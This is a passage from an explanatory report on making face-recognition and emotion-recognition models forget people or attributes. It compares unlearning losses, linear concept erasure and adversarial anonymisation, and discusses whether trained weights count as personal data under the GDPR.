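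Zakharov tested both losses by making a model forget ten people from a collection of celebrity photographs, using about 15 photographs of each person to make the model forget them and about 15 others for testing. Zakharov then used each test photograph to search a gallery. Mean average precision measures how near the top of the results the person's other photographs appear, and is 100 per cent if they always fill the first places. The table also shows how often the top result was the right person, and how often the model assigned a photograph to the right name from its fixed list.

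| Method | Mean average precision | Top result correct | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.7% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Random relabelling | 87.7% | 98.2% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 86.8% | 98.2% | 0.6% |
| Boundary Shrink | 60.2% | 96.5% | 5.3% |
| Pairwise dispersion | 17.8% | 67.4% | 0.8% |
| Hard dispersion | 16.0% | 65.9% | 1.3% |

Random relabelling and gradient ascent made the model unable to name the forgotten people but had almost no effect on searches for them, because the model's representations of each person's photographs moved away from the correct name but stayed close to one another. Boundary Shrink, which relabels each photograph with the name the model picks after a small misleading change to the image, only partly separated these representations.

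The dispersion losses did much better and had little effect on the recognition of other people. In a separate test that used frontal views of faces to search for side views, the top result was correct in about 97.3 per cent of searches, down from 97.5 per cent. But about two thirds of searches for a forgotten person still returned that person first. Adding 75,000 photographs of other people to the gallery reduced this to about 57 per cent.

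The pattern was more extreme on VGGFace2, where Zakharov used about 145 photographs of each person to make the model forget them. With pairwise dispersion, mean average precision fell from 89.4 to 4.7 per cent, but the top result was still correct 79.0 per cent of the time. Hard dispersion reduced the share of correct top results to 51.6 per cent. Most of a person's photographs had scattered, but many were still close to at least one other photograph of the same person. Zakharov attributes this partly to near-duplicate photographs and partly to how similar one person's face looks after software crops and aligns it. The pairwise loss may also have contributed, because it allows a few close matches.

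It was harder to make the model unable to recognise some people than others, and the number of photographs didn't explain the difference. A developer that succeeds with ten volunteers therefore can't assume that it will succeed with someone else.

These searches had no match threshold, so a photograph could rank first even if its score was too low for a working system to report. The forgetting may therefore look less effective in these searches than it would be at the arena's gate.

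### Giving each photograph a target

Öztürk and colleagues proposed three other losses and tested them with realistic thresholds. With each loss, the developer also continues ordinary training on the retained people so that the model keeps recognising them.

The centroid push moves each photograph away from the person's average. If c is the direction of the average embedding and x is the embedding of one photograph, the loss is the average of

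1 + x · c.

This takes less computation than comparing every pair. But the average of x · c is the length of the average embedding, so the loss is lowest whenever the embeddings average to zero. An even spread does this, but so do two tight, equal-sized clusters pointing in opposite directions, where about half of the pairs would still match.

Extended CosFace avoids this by treating every photograph of a forgotten person as though it showed a different person. The developer adds one direction to the temporary final layer for each photograph. If x is the embedding, w is the photograph's own direction and v stands for each of the other directions in turn, the penalty is

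−ln [ e^(64(x · w − 0.65)) / (e^(64(x · w − 0.65)) + Σ e^(64 x · v)) ].

The sum covers all the other directions, including those of the retained people. The penalty becomes small only when the photograph fits its own direction better than any other by a margin of 0.65. CosFace training tends to place different people nearly at right angles to each other, so it should do the same to Marta's photographs once the software counts each one as a different person.

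The orthonormal frame fixes the targets in advance. The developer chooses them one at a time from random candidates, each time taking the candidate that is least similar to the directions already in use. The penalty for a photograph with embedding x and target u is

1 − x · u,

which is zero when the embedding points exactly at its target. Two photographs of Marta with nearly perpendicular targets would then score close to zero, like photographs of two strangers. The targets can't all be exactly perpendicular, because a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 such directions and the model already uses 100,000 for the retained people.

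### How well the forgetting worked

Öztürk and colleagues used WebFace4M, a collection of about 4.2 million photographs of 205,990 people. They chose the 1,000 people to forget from outside the training set. For each person, they used 80 per cent of the photographs, about 25 on average, for the forgetting. They held back the rest to test whether the model had forgotten the person or only particular pictures.

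The table gives the results at strict settings, which allow one false match per 10,000 comparisons or one false identification per 10,000 searches. The first two columns of figures should be low and the last two high.

| Method | Forgotten people matched, photographs used for forgetting | Forgotten people matched, new photographs | Trained people identified | Other untrained people identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
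| Original model | 91.2% | 91.2% | 90.2% | 74.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 99.8% | 82.9% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| CURE | 35.1% | 25.6% | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| Pairwise dispersion | 16.5% | 21.6% | 94.6% | 62.2% |
| Hard dispersion | 9.7% | 12.8% | 93.3% | 64.9% |
| Centroid push | 42.3% | 48.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Extended CosFace | 0.1% | 23.2% | 95.1% | 68.3% |
| Orthonormal frame | 0% | 10.6% | 69.4% | 55.3% |

The orthonormal frame was the most effective at forgetting. It came close to strong forgetting for the photographs it had used, where the Wasserstein distance from strangers' scores fell from 0.48 to 0.006. The distance was 0.11 for pairs of new photographs, so forgetting there was only weak. If the operator relaxed the threshold to allow one false match in 100, the model matched 38.0 per cent of the new pairs, slightly more than the 33.0 per cent after hard dispersion.

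When the arena compares Marta's face at the gate with an old photograph, only one of the two pictures is new. The orthonormal frame reduced such matches to 0.5 per cent, compared with 10.3 per cent for hard dispersion. The operator could get around this by taking two new photographs of her.

With the orthonormal frame, the model correctly identified 69.4 per cent of photographs of people in its training set, down from 90.2 per cent. The last column matters more to a customer such as the arena, because most of its visitors were probably never in the developer's training set. Every method made identification worse for people outside the training set, even those that improved it for people in the set. Accuracy fell less when the system only had to check one claimed identity. In that test, the orthonormal frame reduced correct matches from 98.8 to 95.2 per cent for people outside the training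 set.

The centroid push did badly on both counts. The altered model also matched photographs of two different forgotten people in 26.5 per cent of comparisons, which suggests that it had moved many people's photographs to the same few places. Their templates then scored highly against strangers. To keep false identifications at one in 10,000, Öztürk and colleagues had to set the threshold so high that the model identified nobody in either the trained or the untrained comparison group.

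Neither method designed for unlearning training data worked in this setting. NegGrad+, which trains the model on everyone else while raising its error on the forgotten people, made those people's used photographs easier to match. Pushing all of a person's photographs away from the same direction doesn't necessarily push them away from one another. Chen and colleagues found something similar with pedestrians. After NegGrad+, SalUn or LOFT, mean average precision for the deleted people was at least 99.0 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for the original model and 77.3 per cent for a retrained one.

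CURE, which moves the forgotten photographs towards distant clusters, reduced matching but ruined the model for everybody else. The scores between different people moved by 0.94 on average. Since those scores started near zero and can't exceed 1, the model must have given nearly every face almost the same embedding. Shivam and colleagues had reported much milder damage, with the altered model still 97 per cent accurate on a standard test of comparing unfamiliar faces. The settings may explain part of the difference. Öztürk and colleagues gave all the methods the same number of training passes and started CURE at ten times its original learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. Their result therefore doesn't show that CURE always does this much damage.

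### More people and larger models

When Öztürk and colleagues raised the number of people to forget from 1,000 to 5,000, the orthonormal frame still worked well on the forgotten people, matching 0.9 per cent of pairs of used photographs and 4.2 per cent of pairs of new ones. But correct identification of trained people fell to 44.7 per cent. Pairwise dispersion also became much more damaging, reducing correct identification to 18.5 per cent. Hard dispersion kept correct identification at 91.2 per cent but matched 11.8 per cent of pairs of new photographs of the forgotten people.

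The effect on accuracy also depended on the type of model. After the orthonormal frame made ViT-B, a transformer model, forget 1,000 people, it still identified 98.2 per cent of trained people correctly, compared with 100 per cent before. The figure for untrained people fell only from 70.2 to 69.9 per cent. So forgetting doesn't have to reduce accuracy as much as it did on the first model. Hard dispersion, however, reduced accuracy more on the transformer than on the first model, with correct identification of trained people falling to 87.5 per cent.

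Öztürk and colleagues recommend the orthonormal frame when forgotten people's scores must look like strangers', and hard dispersion when staying below the threshold is enough. They didn't test forgetting 5,000 people on the transformers, so it is unclear whether the downsides would stay small as requests accumulated.

### Why old templates must also go

An altered model can recognise Marta again if somebody already knows which photographs show her, and a gallery stores this information. Öztürk and colleagues simulated a gallery by averaging the altered model's embeddings of each forgotten person's used photographs into a template. They then compared new photographs with the template, using a threshold that allowed one false match in 1,000. For extended CosFace, the match rate rose from 12 per cent with a single stored photograph to 95 per cent with the averaged template. For the orthonormal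 frame, it rose from 1 to 27 per cent.

Averaging works because forgetting leaves a small common part in the embeddings. Suppose each embedding of Marta combines a weak component that all her photographs share with a strong component unique to that photograph, and that the unique components are at right angles to one another. If two photographs score 0.15, a new photograph scores

0.15 / √(0.15 + 0.85/n)

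against a template averaged from n photographs. The unique parts partly cancel out in the average, whereas the shared part remains. With five photographs the score is about 0.27, and with 25 it is about 0.35, which is above the threshold of 0.30.

Changing the model therefore doesn't replace deleting records. The arena would still have to erase Marta's template and sign-up photographs, and stop using the old model, which would recognise her as accurately as before.

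### Signs that the developer altered the model

Forgetting can also leave visible traces, because it changes the scores of people who did not ask to be forgotten. Öztürk and colleagues call this change the model's footprint. They calculate it by adding two Wasserstein distances between the original and altered models' scores, one for the trained people's same-person scores and one for pairs of different people. For 1,000 forgotten people, the footprint was 0.015 with hard dispersion and 0.10 with the orthonormal frame. For 5,000 people, the orthonormal frame's footprint grew to 0.24.

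Someone who knows how the original model's scores were distributed can notice such a change without knowing who asked to be forgotten. A large footprint suggests only that the developer changed the model in an unusual way, and doesn't identify Marta. Under weak forgetting, however, the forgotten people's scores still form a recognisable group between strangers' scores and ordinary same-person scores, which could help someone link those people's photographs again.

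The size of the footprint doesn't always show whether a change is harmful, because the footprint counts any change in the scores. Hard dispersion made the people the model was trained on slightly easier to tell apart, while the orthonormal frame made them harder to tell apart, and both effects add to the footprint.

### Objections to adversarial forgetting

The most practical objection is that the developer needs several photographs of Marta from separate occasions. With only one, a dispersion loss has no pair to push apart. The orthonormal frame could give a single photograph a target, but Öztürk and colleagues didn't test how few photographs would be enough. The developer already has forty photographs of Marta, but somebody who was never in its collection would have to send several to a company that previously had none. Fan and colleagues needed only one new photograph per person, but their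 method reduces the effect of training on an age model and doesn't try to prevent recognition.

The author's own objection is that the developer would also have to keep the photographs. Every new version of the model would recognise Marta again, so the developer would have to repeat the forgetting each time. A block list has the same drawback. Other companies' models would be unaffected, so Marta would need to send her photographs to each company.

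A related objection, also the author's own, is that this kind of forgetting conflicts with the aim of removing a person's influence from the weights. In the main experiment, the altered model trained for 40 passes on photographs that the original model had never used. If Marta wants the developer to stop using her face, training the model to scatter her photographs goes against her wish, because it uses her face again.

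The effect on other people is harder to judge. If 100 people in the developer's collection asked each year, requests would reach 1,000 in ten years. But an open-set model can recognise anybody, so people outside the collection also have a reason to ask, and requests could arrive much faster. The results on ViT-B suggest that a developer could handle 1,000 people with little effect on others. There is no evidence beyond 5,000 people, and Öztürk and colleagues leave open what would happen as the number approached half the population.

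The forgotten people themselves could suffer some of the harm. After hard dispersion, the model matched photographs of two different forgotten people in 1.2 per cent of comparisons, although the threshold allowed a false-match rate of only 0.01 per cent. If the police used that model, Marta could become a suspect because she resembled another person who had asked to be forgotten. The orthonormal frame didn't have this problem.

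In the author's view, the most serious objection concerns people with a legal duty to be identifiable. Öztürk and colleagues give the example of a surveillance picture that should no longer match the photograph in the person's genuine identity document. A border officer or a court may need that match. Suppose a court bans a violent fan from an arena, and the fan asks the developer to make the model forget them. If the developer agrees without checking, the arena can no longer use the model to enforce the ban at the gate.

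The GDPR's exceptions for legal obligations and official authority partly answer this objection, because a border agency could refuse a request. But the exceptions depend on why each organisation processes the data, and one developer may sell the same model to an arena and a border agency. The developer could supply an altered version to the arena and the original to the agency, but anybody with access to both could compare their scores and find the people whose photographs matched only in the original.

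Marta also can't choose where the altered model fails to recognise her. If a passport gate used it, the gate would probably reject her passport, and she would have to queue for an officer. Deleting her template from the arena's gallery, by contrast, affects only the arena. Adversarial forgetting could help when an operator collects faces without asking and refuses to delete them, but only if that operator uses a model whose developer has agreed to make it unable to recognise her.

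## Removing emotion information

Even if the arena's recognition model could no longer match Marta, a separate model would still label her expression from the gate cameras' images. A request to "remove my emotion data" could refer to four different operations, each of which protects something different.

| Operation | What it protects | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an emotion category from an expression classifier | Nobody receives that label any more | The classifier gives everybody one of the other labels |
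| Withdraw one person's images from an expression classifier | The person's photographs no longer influence the model | The classifier still labels that person's expression |
| Strip expression from identity embeddings | Stored embeddings reveal less about a person's mood | The system still recognises the person |
| Strip identity from expression features | The person whose expression is measured stays anonymous | The system still measures expressions |

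### Deleting an emotion category

Fang and colleagues tested LOFT, their method of filtering a model's features, on RAF-DB, a collection of face photographs labelled with seven emotions. They trained a classifier on 12,271 of the photographs and chose "fear" at random as the emotion to delete. The table gives the accuracy on photographs that weren't used in training.

| Method | Uses retained photographs? | Accuracy on "fear" | Accuracy on the other six emotions |
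|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Yes | 56.76% | 85.10% |
| Retraining | Yes | 0% | 84.90% |
| Gradient ascent | No | 0% | 76.75% |
| Random relabelling | No | 5.41% | 79.93% |
| Random relabelling | Yes | 0% | 84.10% |
| SalUn | No | 2.70% | 82.53% |
| SalUn | Yes | 0% | 84.57% |
| LOFT | Only their features | 0% | 84.90% |

LOFT matched the retrained model on both measures, which it had not done in the identity test. However, the figures for "fear" are based on few photographs. Judging by the percentages, there were 281 in the training set and 74 in the test set, and the original model labelled only 42 of those 74 correctly.

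Removing the "fear" category probably doesn't protect anybody. The classifier still has to give a frightened visitor one of the six remaining labels. "Surprise" might do no harm, but "anger" could lead a steward to approach the visitor. The original model correctly classified about 57 per cent of the frightened faces, whereas the altered model misclassifies all of them. If the main problem with emotion recognition is that it makes mistakes, deleting a category makes the problem worse for people who show that emotion.

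If the main problem is exposure, the deletion helps a little, because the arena can no longer search its records for the label "fear". But frightened faces may still produce a recognisable pattern of scores across the other six emotions. LOFT also leaves the backbone unchanged, so an operator with the whole model and some labelled photographs could train a new final layer that includes fear. The developer could not solve the problem by leaving frightened faces unlabelled either, because if only those faces had no label, a missing label would mean fear.

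A multi-label model avoids the forced choice because it answers a separate yes-or-no question about each attribute, such as whether a person is smiling or wearing glasses. If the developer deletes "smiling", the model doesn't have to choose another label instead. *i Forgot About You* (Hossain, Marasco and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of deleting an attribute. Weight filtering finds the weights that matter most to the unwanted attribute and resets them. Weight pruning removes weights according to their importance to that attribute, while trying to spare those that other attributes also use.

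Pruning worked better. The pruned model predicted the forgotten attribute only 0.11 per cent of the time and kept more than 93 per cent accuracy on the other attributes. Pruning was also up to 35.5 times as fast as retraining.

The remaining attributes can still reveal the deleted one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, and found that smiling was 68 percentage points more common among people labelled as having high cheekbones than among those without that label. This is probably because a smile lifts the cheeks. A developer that deleted "smiling" but kept "high cheekbones" would therefore leave customers with a fairly good substitute.

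### Withdrawing one person's images

Marta might instead ask the developer to remove the effect of her forty photographs from the expression classifier. Fang and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues tested deleting labels rather than individual people's data, so their results don't show whether this would work. The closest experiment is Choi and Na's test on MUCAC, where detecting smiles was one of the model's three tasks. Even before unlearning, an attacker could barely tell who was in that model's training data.

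An emotion model could retain more than that. The RAF-DB classifier labelled all of its training photographs correctly, but only 57 per cent of new frightened faces and 85 per cent of other new faces. This gap suggests that it had memorised many individual pictures, so there would be something to remove if a person withdrew her photographs. As with an age model, the aim would be for the model to treat her face like a stranger's, not to misread it.

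To withdraw Marta's photographs, the developer would have to find them, which may be difficult in a collection labelled only by expression, and erase their labels. Even then, the arena's cameras could still label her mood from her face on her next visit.

### Expression in identity embeddings

Training a recognition model to identify people doesn't remove information about expression from its embeddings, even though ignoring expression would help it match a smiling photograph of someone to a frowning one.

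In *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*, Colón, Castillo and O'Toole (2021) used a network trained to identify people from 5.7 million images. They computed embeddings of images of 58 actors, each showing seven expressions and viewed from five angles. They then trained linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the embedding by a weight and add up the results, to predict the expression. Even for actors and angles that were not in a classifier's training data, accuracy ranged from 42.0 per cent for fear to 76.8 per cent for happiness, compared with about 14.3 per cent for guessing.

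Posed expressions are easier to classify than those in everyday pictures. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) tested the embeddings that two widely used recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, produced from celebrity photographs. A classifier predicted whether the person was smiling with 80.1 per cent accuracy from FaceNet embeddings and 71.7 per cent from ArcFace embeddings, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the half of the photographs where the classifier was most confident, accuracy rose to 92.9 and 82.1 per cent. Expression was harder to classify than gender, which the classifier got right at least 98 per cent of the time with both models.

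A developer can't remove emotion information by deleting a few numbers from each embedding, because the information is spread across almost all of the embedding. *Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2020) discarded a random 90 per cent of the numbers, and a classifier trained on the rest still recognised emotions with about 70 per cent accuracy.

For Marta, the embeddings that the gate computes on each visit matter more than the template in the gallery. The template averages five sign-up photographs, so it reveals at most how she looked that day. If the arena logged every embedding, somebody could later estimate her expression at each match, even if the arena had never bought an emotion model. Removing expression from the embeddings is meant to prevent this.

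### Emotion-blind embeddings

Peña and colleagues adapted two existing methods to produce embeddings that carry less information about emotion. The first, SensitiveNets, leaves the recognition model unchanged and adds a small network that transforms its embeddings. Training works as follows:

1. The developer trains an emotion classifier on the original embeddings.
2. The software takes three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. One part of the penalty is small when the two photographs of the same person stay closer together than photographs of different people.
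3. Another part of the penalty is log(1 + |0.9 − p|) for each photograph, where p is the probability that the emotion classifier assigns to "neutral". If p is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.59. If p is 0.9, it is zero.
4. The developer adjusts the small network to reduce the total penalty, which makes every face look neutral to the classifier.
5. The developer retrains the classifier on the new embeddings, so that it can pick up any remaining signs of emotion, and repeats the process.

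The second method, Learning not to Learn, retrains the recognition model itself while penalizing mutual information, a measure of how much the embedding reveals about the emotion.

Peña and colleagues then trained new classifiers of three standard types on the transformed embeddings. Guessing would be right 16.7 per cent of the time for emotion and 50 per cent for identity, where the task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person.

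| Task | Original embeddings | SensitiveNets | Learning not to Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 96.8% | 96.3% | 59.4% |
| Gender | 99.2% | 98.9% | 72.7% |
| Emotion, neural network | 88.1% | 59.6% | 41.6% |
| Emotion, support vector machine | 88.1% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Emotion, random forest | 77.4% | 58.3% | 44.7% |

SensitiveNets barely affected face recognition. After it was applied, a support vector machine could identify emotion no better than guessing, but a neural network still recognised it in about six photographs out of ten. A developer that tested only with the support vector machine might therefore announce that the emotion information was gone. Learning not to Learn left less emotion information that the neural network could detect, but it made the embeddings almost useless for recognising people. Peña and colleagues acknowledge that some emotion information remained after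 both methods.

Removing expression can also reduce its influence on unrelated decisions. In another test, Peña and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive, on data in which most of the "attractive" faces were smiling and most of the others were not. With the original embeddings, the classifier correctly identified 84.2 per cent of the smiling "attractive" faces but only 66.7 per cent of the unsmiling ones. SensitiveNets reduced this gap from about 17 percentage points to about 8. The same problem would be more worrying if an employer used face embeddings to sort job applicants, though the test didn't cover this.

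### What linear erasure guarantees

Training against one classifier does not prove that another will fail. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) comes with a proof, but only for linear predictors. It changes the embeddings so that two groups, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, have exactly the same average. According to He and colleagues, no linear predictor then has a lower expected error than one that gives the same answer for every face. This holds for any convex measure of error, including the standard ones for training linear classifiers.

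For an embedding x, the formula is

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the embeddings. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. P then projects them onto the direction in which the two groups' averages differ, and Σ^(1/2) reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes only that direction. Among all linear transformations, with or without a constant shift, that make the averages equal, this one changes the embeddings least.

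The developer needs labelled photographs only to calculate the formula. *LEACE* (2023) describes then applying the same formula to unlabelled data, so the software at the gate could hide whether Marta was smiling without a label for her expression.

Smiling and unsmiling faces can still differ after LEACE makes their averages equal. Suppose each rescaled embedding had only two numbers, and smiling faces averaged (0.5, 0) while unsmiling faces averaged (−0.5, 0). LEACE would set the first number to zero, so both groups would average (0, 0). But if the second number were near 1.4 for half of the smiling faces, near −1.4 for the other half, and near 0 for the unsmiling faces, checking whether it was far from zero would identify nearly every smile. A small neural network can apply that rule, but a linear classifier can't.

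He and colleagues found that this happens with real photographs. They applied LEACE to embeddings of CelebA faces from four general-purpose image models and tried to recover the erased attributes, which included many that have nothing to do with emotion. They measured how often a classifier gave a higher score to a random face with the attribute than to a random face without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

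- A linear classifier, tested on the photographs used to calculate LEACE, scored exactly 0.5, as the proof requires.
- A linear classifier scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on photographs of other people, because the averages of new faces are only approximately equal.
- A small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903 on those photographs.

A developer that tested LEACE only with a linear classifier on its own data would always get a perfect result. None of the four models was a face recognition model, and the experiment didn't test how well LEACE preserves matching. The effect on matching in a 512-dimensional space would probably be small, because LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no attribute and at most six for seven expressions.

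LEACE also causes problems when attributes are correlated. Suppose a casting agency uses the embeddings to look for actors with high cheekbones. Annotators saw high cheekbones far more often on smiling faces, but after LEACE erases smiling, a linear classifier must give smiling and unsmiling faces the same average cheekbone score. It can do this only by underrating some smiling faces or by losing its ability to detect high cheekbones. If it underrates some smiling faces, a person who knows which actors have high cheekbones can use the shifted scores to work out who is smiling.

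He and colleagues propose a variant that removes the smile separately within each group, among faces with high cheekbones and among faces without them. This reduced the loss of accuracy for strongly associated attributes, but the improvement across all 85 pairs of attributes wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The variant also guarantees protection only against linear classifiers.

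### Stripping identity from expression features

Some organisations want to measure people's expressions without identifying them. The arena, for example, might want only a nightly count of happy faces. Its expression classifier doesn't output names, but the intermediate features it computes can identify people.

Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, trained a network only to label expressions and then added a new final layer to identify 70 actors from its features. The network named the right actor in 20.2 per cent of photographs taken from an angle the final layer hadn't seen, compared with 1.4 per cent for guessing. A network trained on aerial pictures of land did even better, with 29.6 per cent, so learning about expressions wasn't necessarily the cause. Image features seem to carry identity by default, and a developer has to remove it deliberately.

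The usual approach is adversarial training, which sets two parts of a system against each other. An encoder turns the photograph into features. An emotion classifier predicts the expression from those features, while an adversary, which is another classifier, tries to identify the person. The developer alternates between two steps. It trains the adversary to identify people as well as it can, and then adjusts the encoder and the emotion classifier to minimise

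L(emotion) − λ · L(identity),

where each L is a classifier's error and λ sets how much weight privacy gets. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary fails. If λ is too small, identity remains in the features, and if it is too large, the encoder may discard details that the emotion classifier needs.

*An adversarial learning framework for preserving users' anonymity in face-based emotion recognition* (Narula, Wang and Chaspari, 2020) applied this idea to two small collections of face photographs. Compared with networks trained for only one of the two tasks, its system preserved the accuracy of emotion recognition and made identification worse. Small collections contain few people and fairly uniform pictures, so the results demonstrate the method but don't test how it would work in a crowd.

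An earlier system, described in *VGAN-Based Image Representation Learning for Privacy-Preserving Facial Expression Recognition* (2018), can instead replace the face with a realistic picture of a different person with the same expression. In one test scenario, expression recognition was 93.02 per cent accurate on one dataset and 82.33 per cent on another. The tests included an attacker who knew nothing about the method and a better-informed one who trained an identity classifier on the altered images. The better-informed attacker matters more, because a classifier trained on ordinary faces may fail only because the altered pictures look unfamiliar.

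*Facial Expression Recognition with Controlled Privacy Preservation and Feature Compensation* (2024) extends identity removal to video. The method separates each image into low frequencies, which hold broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies, which hold fine detail such as creases around the mouth. Identity is mostly in the low frequencies and expression in the high ones, but the two overlap, so the method removes identity from both. It uses a separate control for each to maximise an identity classifier's error. Another component then restores detail that helps recognise expressions.

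That system's closed-set privacy test is weak evidence of anonymity, because Zakharov's experiments showed that a model can lose the ability to name people and still find them in searches. A stronger test would check whether a newly trained matcher could link two videos of a person who was not in the training data.

### Recovering suppressed attributes

Researchers have also attacked protected face embeddings directly, mostly to recover gender, age or race. They usually call such attributes *soft biometrics*, meaning traits that describe a person without identifying them.

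*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021) recovered gender from embeddings protected by two suppression methods, and concluded that earlier work had overestimated the protection. It also notes that results are hard to compare because developers tested their methods on different datasets with different measures. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) examined newer systems meant to recognise people without exposing their faces. Its attack used distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, and recovered identity from the protected templates, along with gender, race and age. Those three attributes were also visible in faces that it regenerated from the templates.

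These results don't transfer directly to expression. Gender hardly ever changes between two photographs of the same person, so an embedding that matches Marta's other photographs will tend to resemble other women's embeddings too. Removing gender completely may therefore prevent good recognition. Expression does change between photographs and isn't needed to recognize someone. Schwartz and colleagues found that the directions separating people and the directions separating expressions became closer to perpendicular in the later layers of their networks. That should make it easier to remove expression information without damaging identity information, and the SensitiveNets results fit this explanation.

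But how the protection failed is relevant to emotion. In each case, developers had shown that the classifiers they tried didn't work, and somebody later tried a better one. Terhörst and colleagues point out that a classifier may fail to find an attribute because it is absent, but also because the pattern is too complex for that classifier or the training data is too scarce.

One alternative to removing information from embeddings is to encrypt them. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) shortens each embedding, transforms it with a template protection scheme, and encrypts it with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compare two embeddings without decrypting them. Classifiers trained to predict soft biometrics did no better than guessing on the encrypted embeddings, and recognition accuracy fell only slightly. Without encryption, every combination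 of the other protections leaked information.

The measure used in that experiment is the suppression rate,

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

The emotion results of Peña and colleagues give SensitiveNets a suppression rate of 0.81 against the support vector machine and 0.32 against the neural network. A suppression rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports the classifier used.

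Encryption protects the embeddings only from people who don't have the key. It would help Marta if a thief copied the arena's gallery, but the arena could still analyse her expression if it held the key or ran an expression classifier on the camera images before encrypting anything.

### Not recognising emotions at all

The arena could also switch off its expression classifier. It doesn't need to know whether Marta is happy to let her in, and she wouldn't have to trust a claim about what remained in the features. This would stop the system from both exposing her feelings and misreading them, while each of the four removal operations leaves some exposure or some error. Removing identity, for instance, doesn't correct a wrong label. Microsoft took a similar step in 2022 when it withdrew emotion inference.

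Switching off the emotion classifier doesn't prevent anyone from building another. Peña and colleagues trained one on roughly 1,100 images, using embeddings from a model made only for identification, and it reached 88.1 per cent accuracy on posed photographs. If the arena kept its old gate embeddings, a later owner could do the same and label visitors' expressions across years of visits. Removing expression information from the embeddings would make this harder, and deleting the embeddings soon after each match would make it impossible.

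The case for removing identity information is stronger where an organisation has a good reason to measure expressions, such as studying how patients respond to treatment. Removing identity from the features could reduce the harm from a leak, as long as the researchers don't also keep the original video. Anyone who obtained the video could identify the patients with ordinary face recognition.

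## Whether a trained face model itself contains personal data

Marta's right to erasure covers the developer's weights, including the copies that the arena and other customers hold, only if the weights are personal data. If they are not, the developer can delete her photographs and keep selling the model, unless a regulator orders the developer to delete the model as a penalty.

Storing personal data counts as processing it, so if the model contains personal data about 100,000 people, the arena too would need a legal ground for keeping it. Any of those people could ask the arena for a copy of their data, even though it has never dealt with most of them.

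Numbers can be personal data, as a phone number is. The dispute is about whether any of the numbers in a model relate to Marta and whether somebody could connect them to her. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether somebody could connect them to her depends on the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify her.

### The Hamburg argument

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) makes the best-known official case that weights are not personal data. It concerns large language models, which split their training text into tokens, usually shorter than words, and learn how the tokens relate to one another. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". After training, the model gives "ller" a high probability of following "Mü" in some contexts, while in others "he" is more likely, forming "Mühe",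 the German word for effort. In the Commissioner's view, these are patterns of language and not information about a woman called Mia Müller.

The Commissioner contrasts tokens with data that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal, such as IP addresses and exam answers, which each have a "targeted association" with one person. Tokens and the learned relations between them lack that association, so the Commissioner concludes that it doesn't matter who might be able to identify somebody.

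Researchers have nevertheless made language models reproduce personal details from their training text. The Commissioner replies that a matching output may be a coincidence, and that checking this requires access to the training data. The attacks also take expertise and money and may break German law. The Court counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't require disproportionate effort.

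On this view, people can ask to have an AI system's inputs and outputs erased, but not anything in the model. A company could also lawfully use a model that its developer trained unlawfully. Other German regulators are less confident. The federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), stresses that AI models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data. The regulator in Baden-Württemberg accepts that numerically coded data may identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

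The Hamburg argument applies to only part of a face model. The backbone's weights are comparable to the relations between tokens, because the model uses them for every face. But in the office-door classifier, the final layer has a separate set of weights to raise each employee's score, so each set is a targeted association with one person.

The temporary final layer of an open-set model is even closer to a stored record. Training leaves Marta's direction near the average of her embeddings, so the direction is much like a template. If the developer kept that layer, it could recognise Marta in a new photograph by comparing the photograph's embedding with her direction. The developer would in effect have a gallery of all 100,000 people.

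### The EDPB's case-by-case test

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish regulator, concludes that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model designed to provide data about the people in its training set can never be anonymous. One of the opinion's examples is a model tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

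Other models may still have "absorbed" personal data in their weights. The EDPB considers such a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that somebody could extract the person's data directly from the model or that queries would produce it, intentionally or not. Regulators should consider the cost, the time, the available technology and any other information that an attacker could obtain. They may demand stronger evidence for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use. A model sold to sports arenas falls somewhere between the two.

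An output filter isn't enough to make a face model anonymous, because regulators must also consider people with direct access to the weights. Extracted data need not be accurate to count as personal data, so a reconstructed face could count even if it were only a fair likeness. The developer also has to document its claim of anonymity, and if the regulator can't confirm the claim, it may find that the developer has failed to show compliance. Passing a test is evidence that the model resists only the attacks the test covered.

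The EDPB suggests recording the ratio between the amount of training data and the number of weights. Fang and colleagues' face classifier had 25.6 million weights and was trained on about 200 people, so it had roughly 128,000 weights per person. If Marta's developer trained a model of the same size on four million photographs of 100,000 people, it would have 256 weights per person and about six per photograph. That would be far too few weights to store everybody's pictures, but 256 numbers is half the length of a 512-number template. The ratio is only a rough guide, since most weights are used for all faces and a model may retain much more about some people than others.

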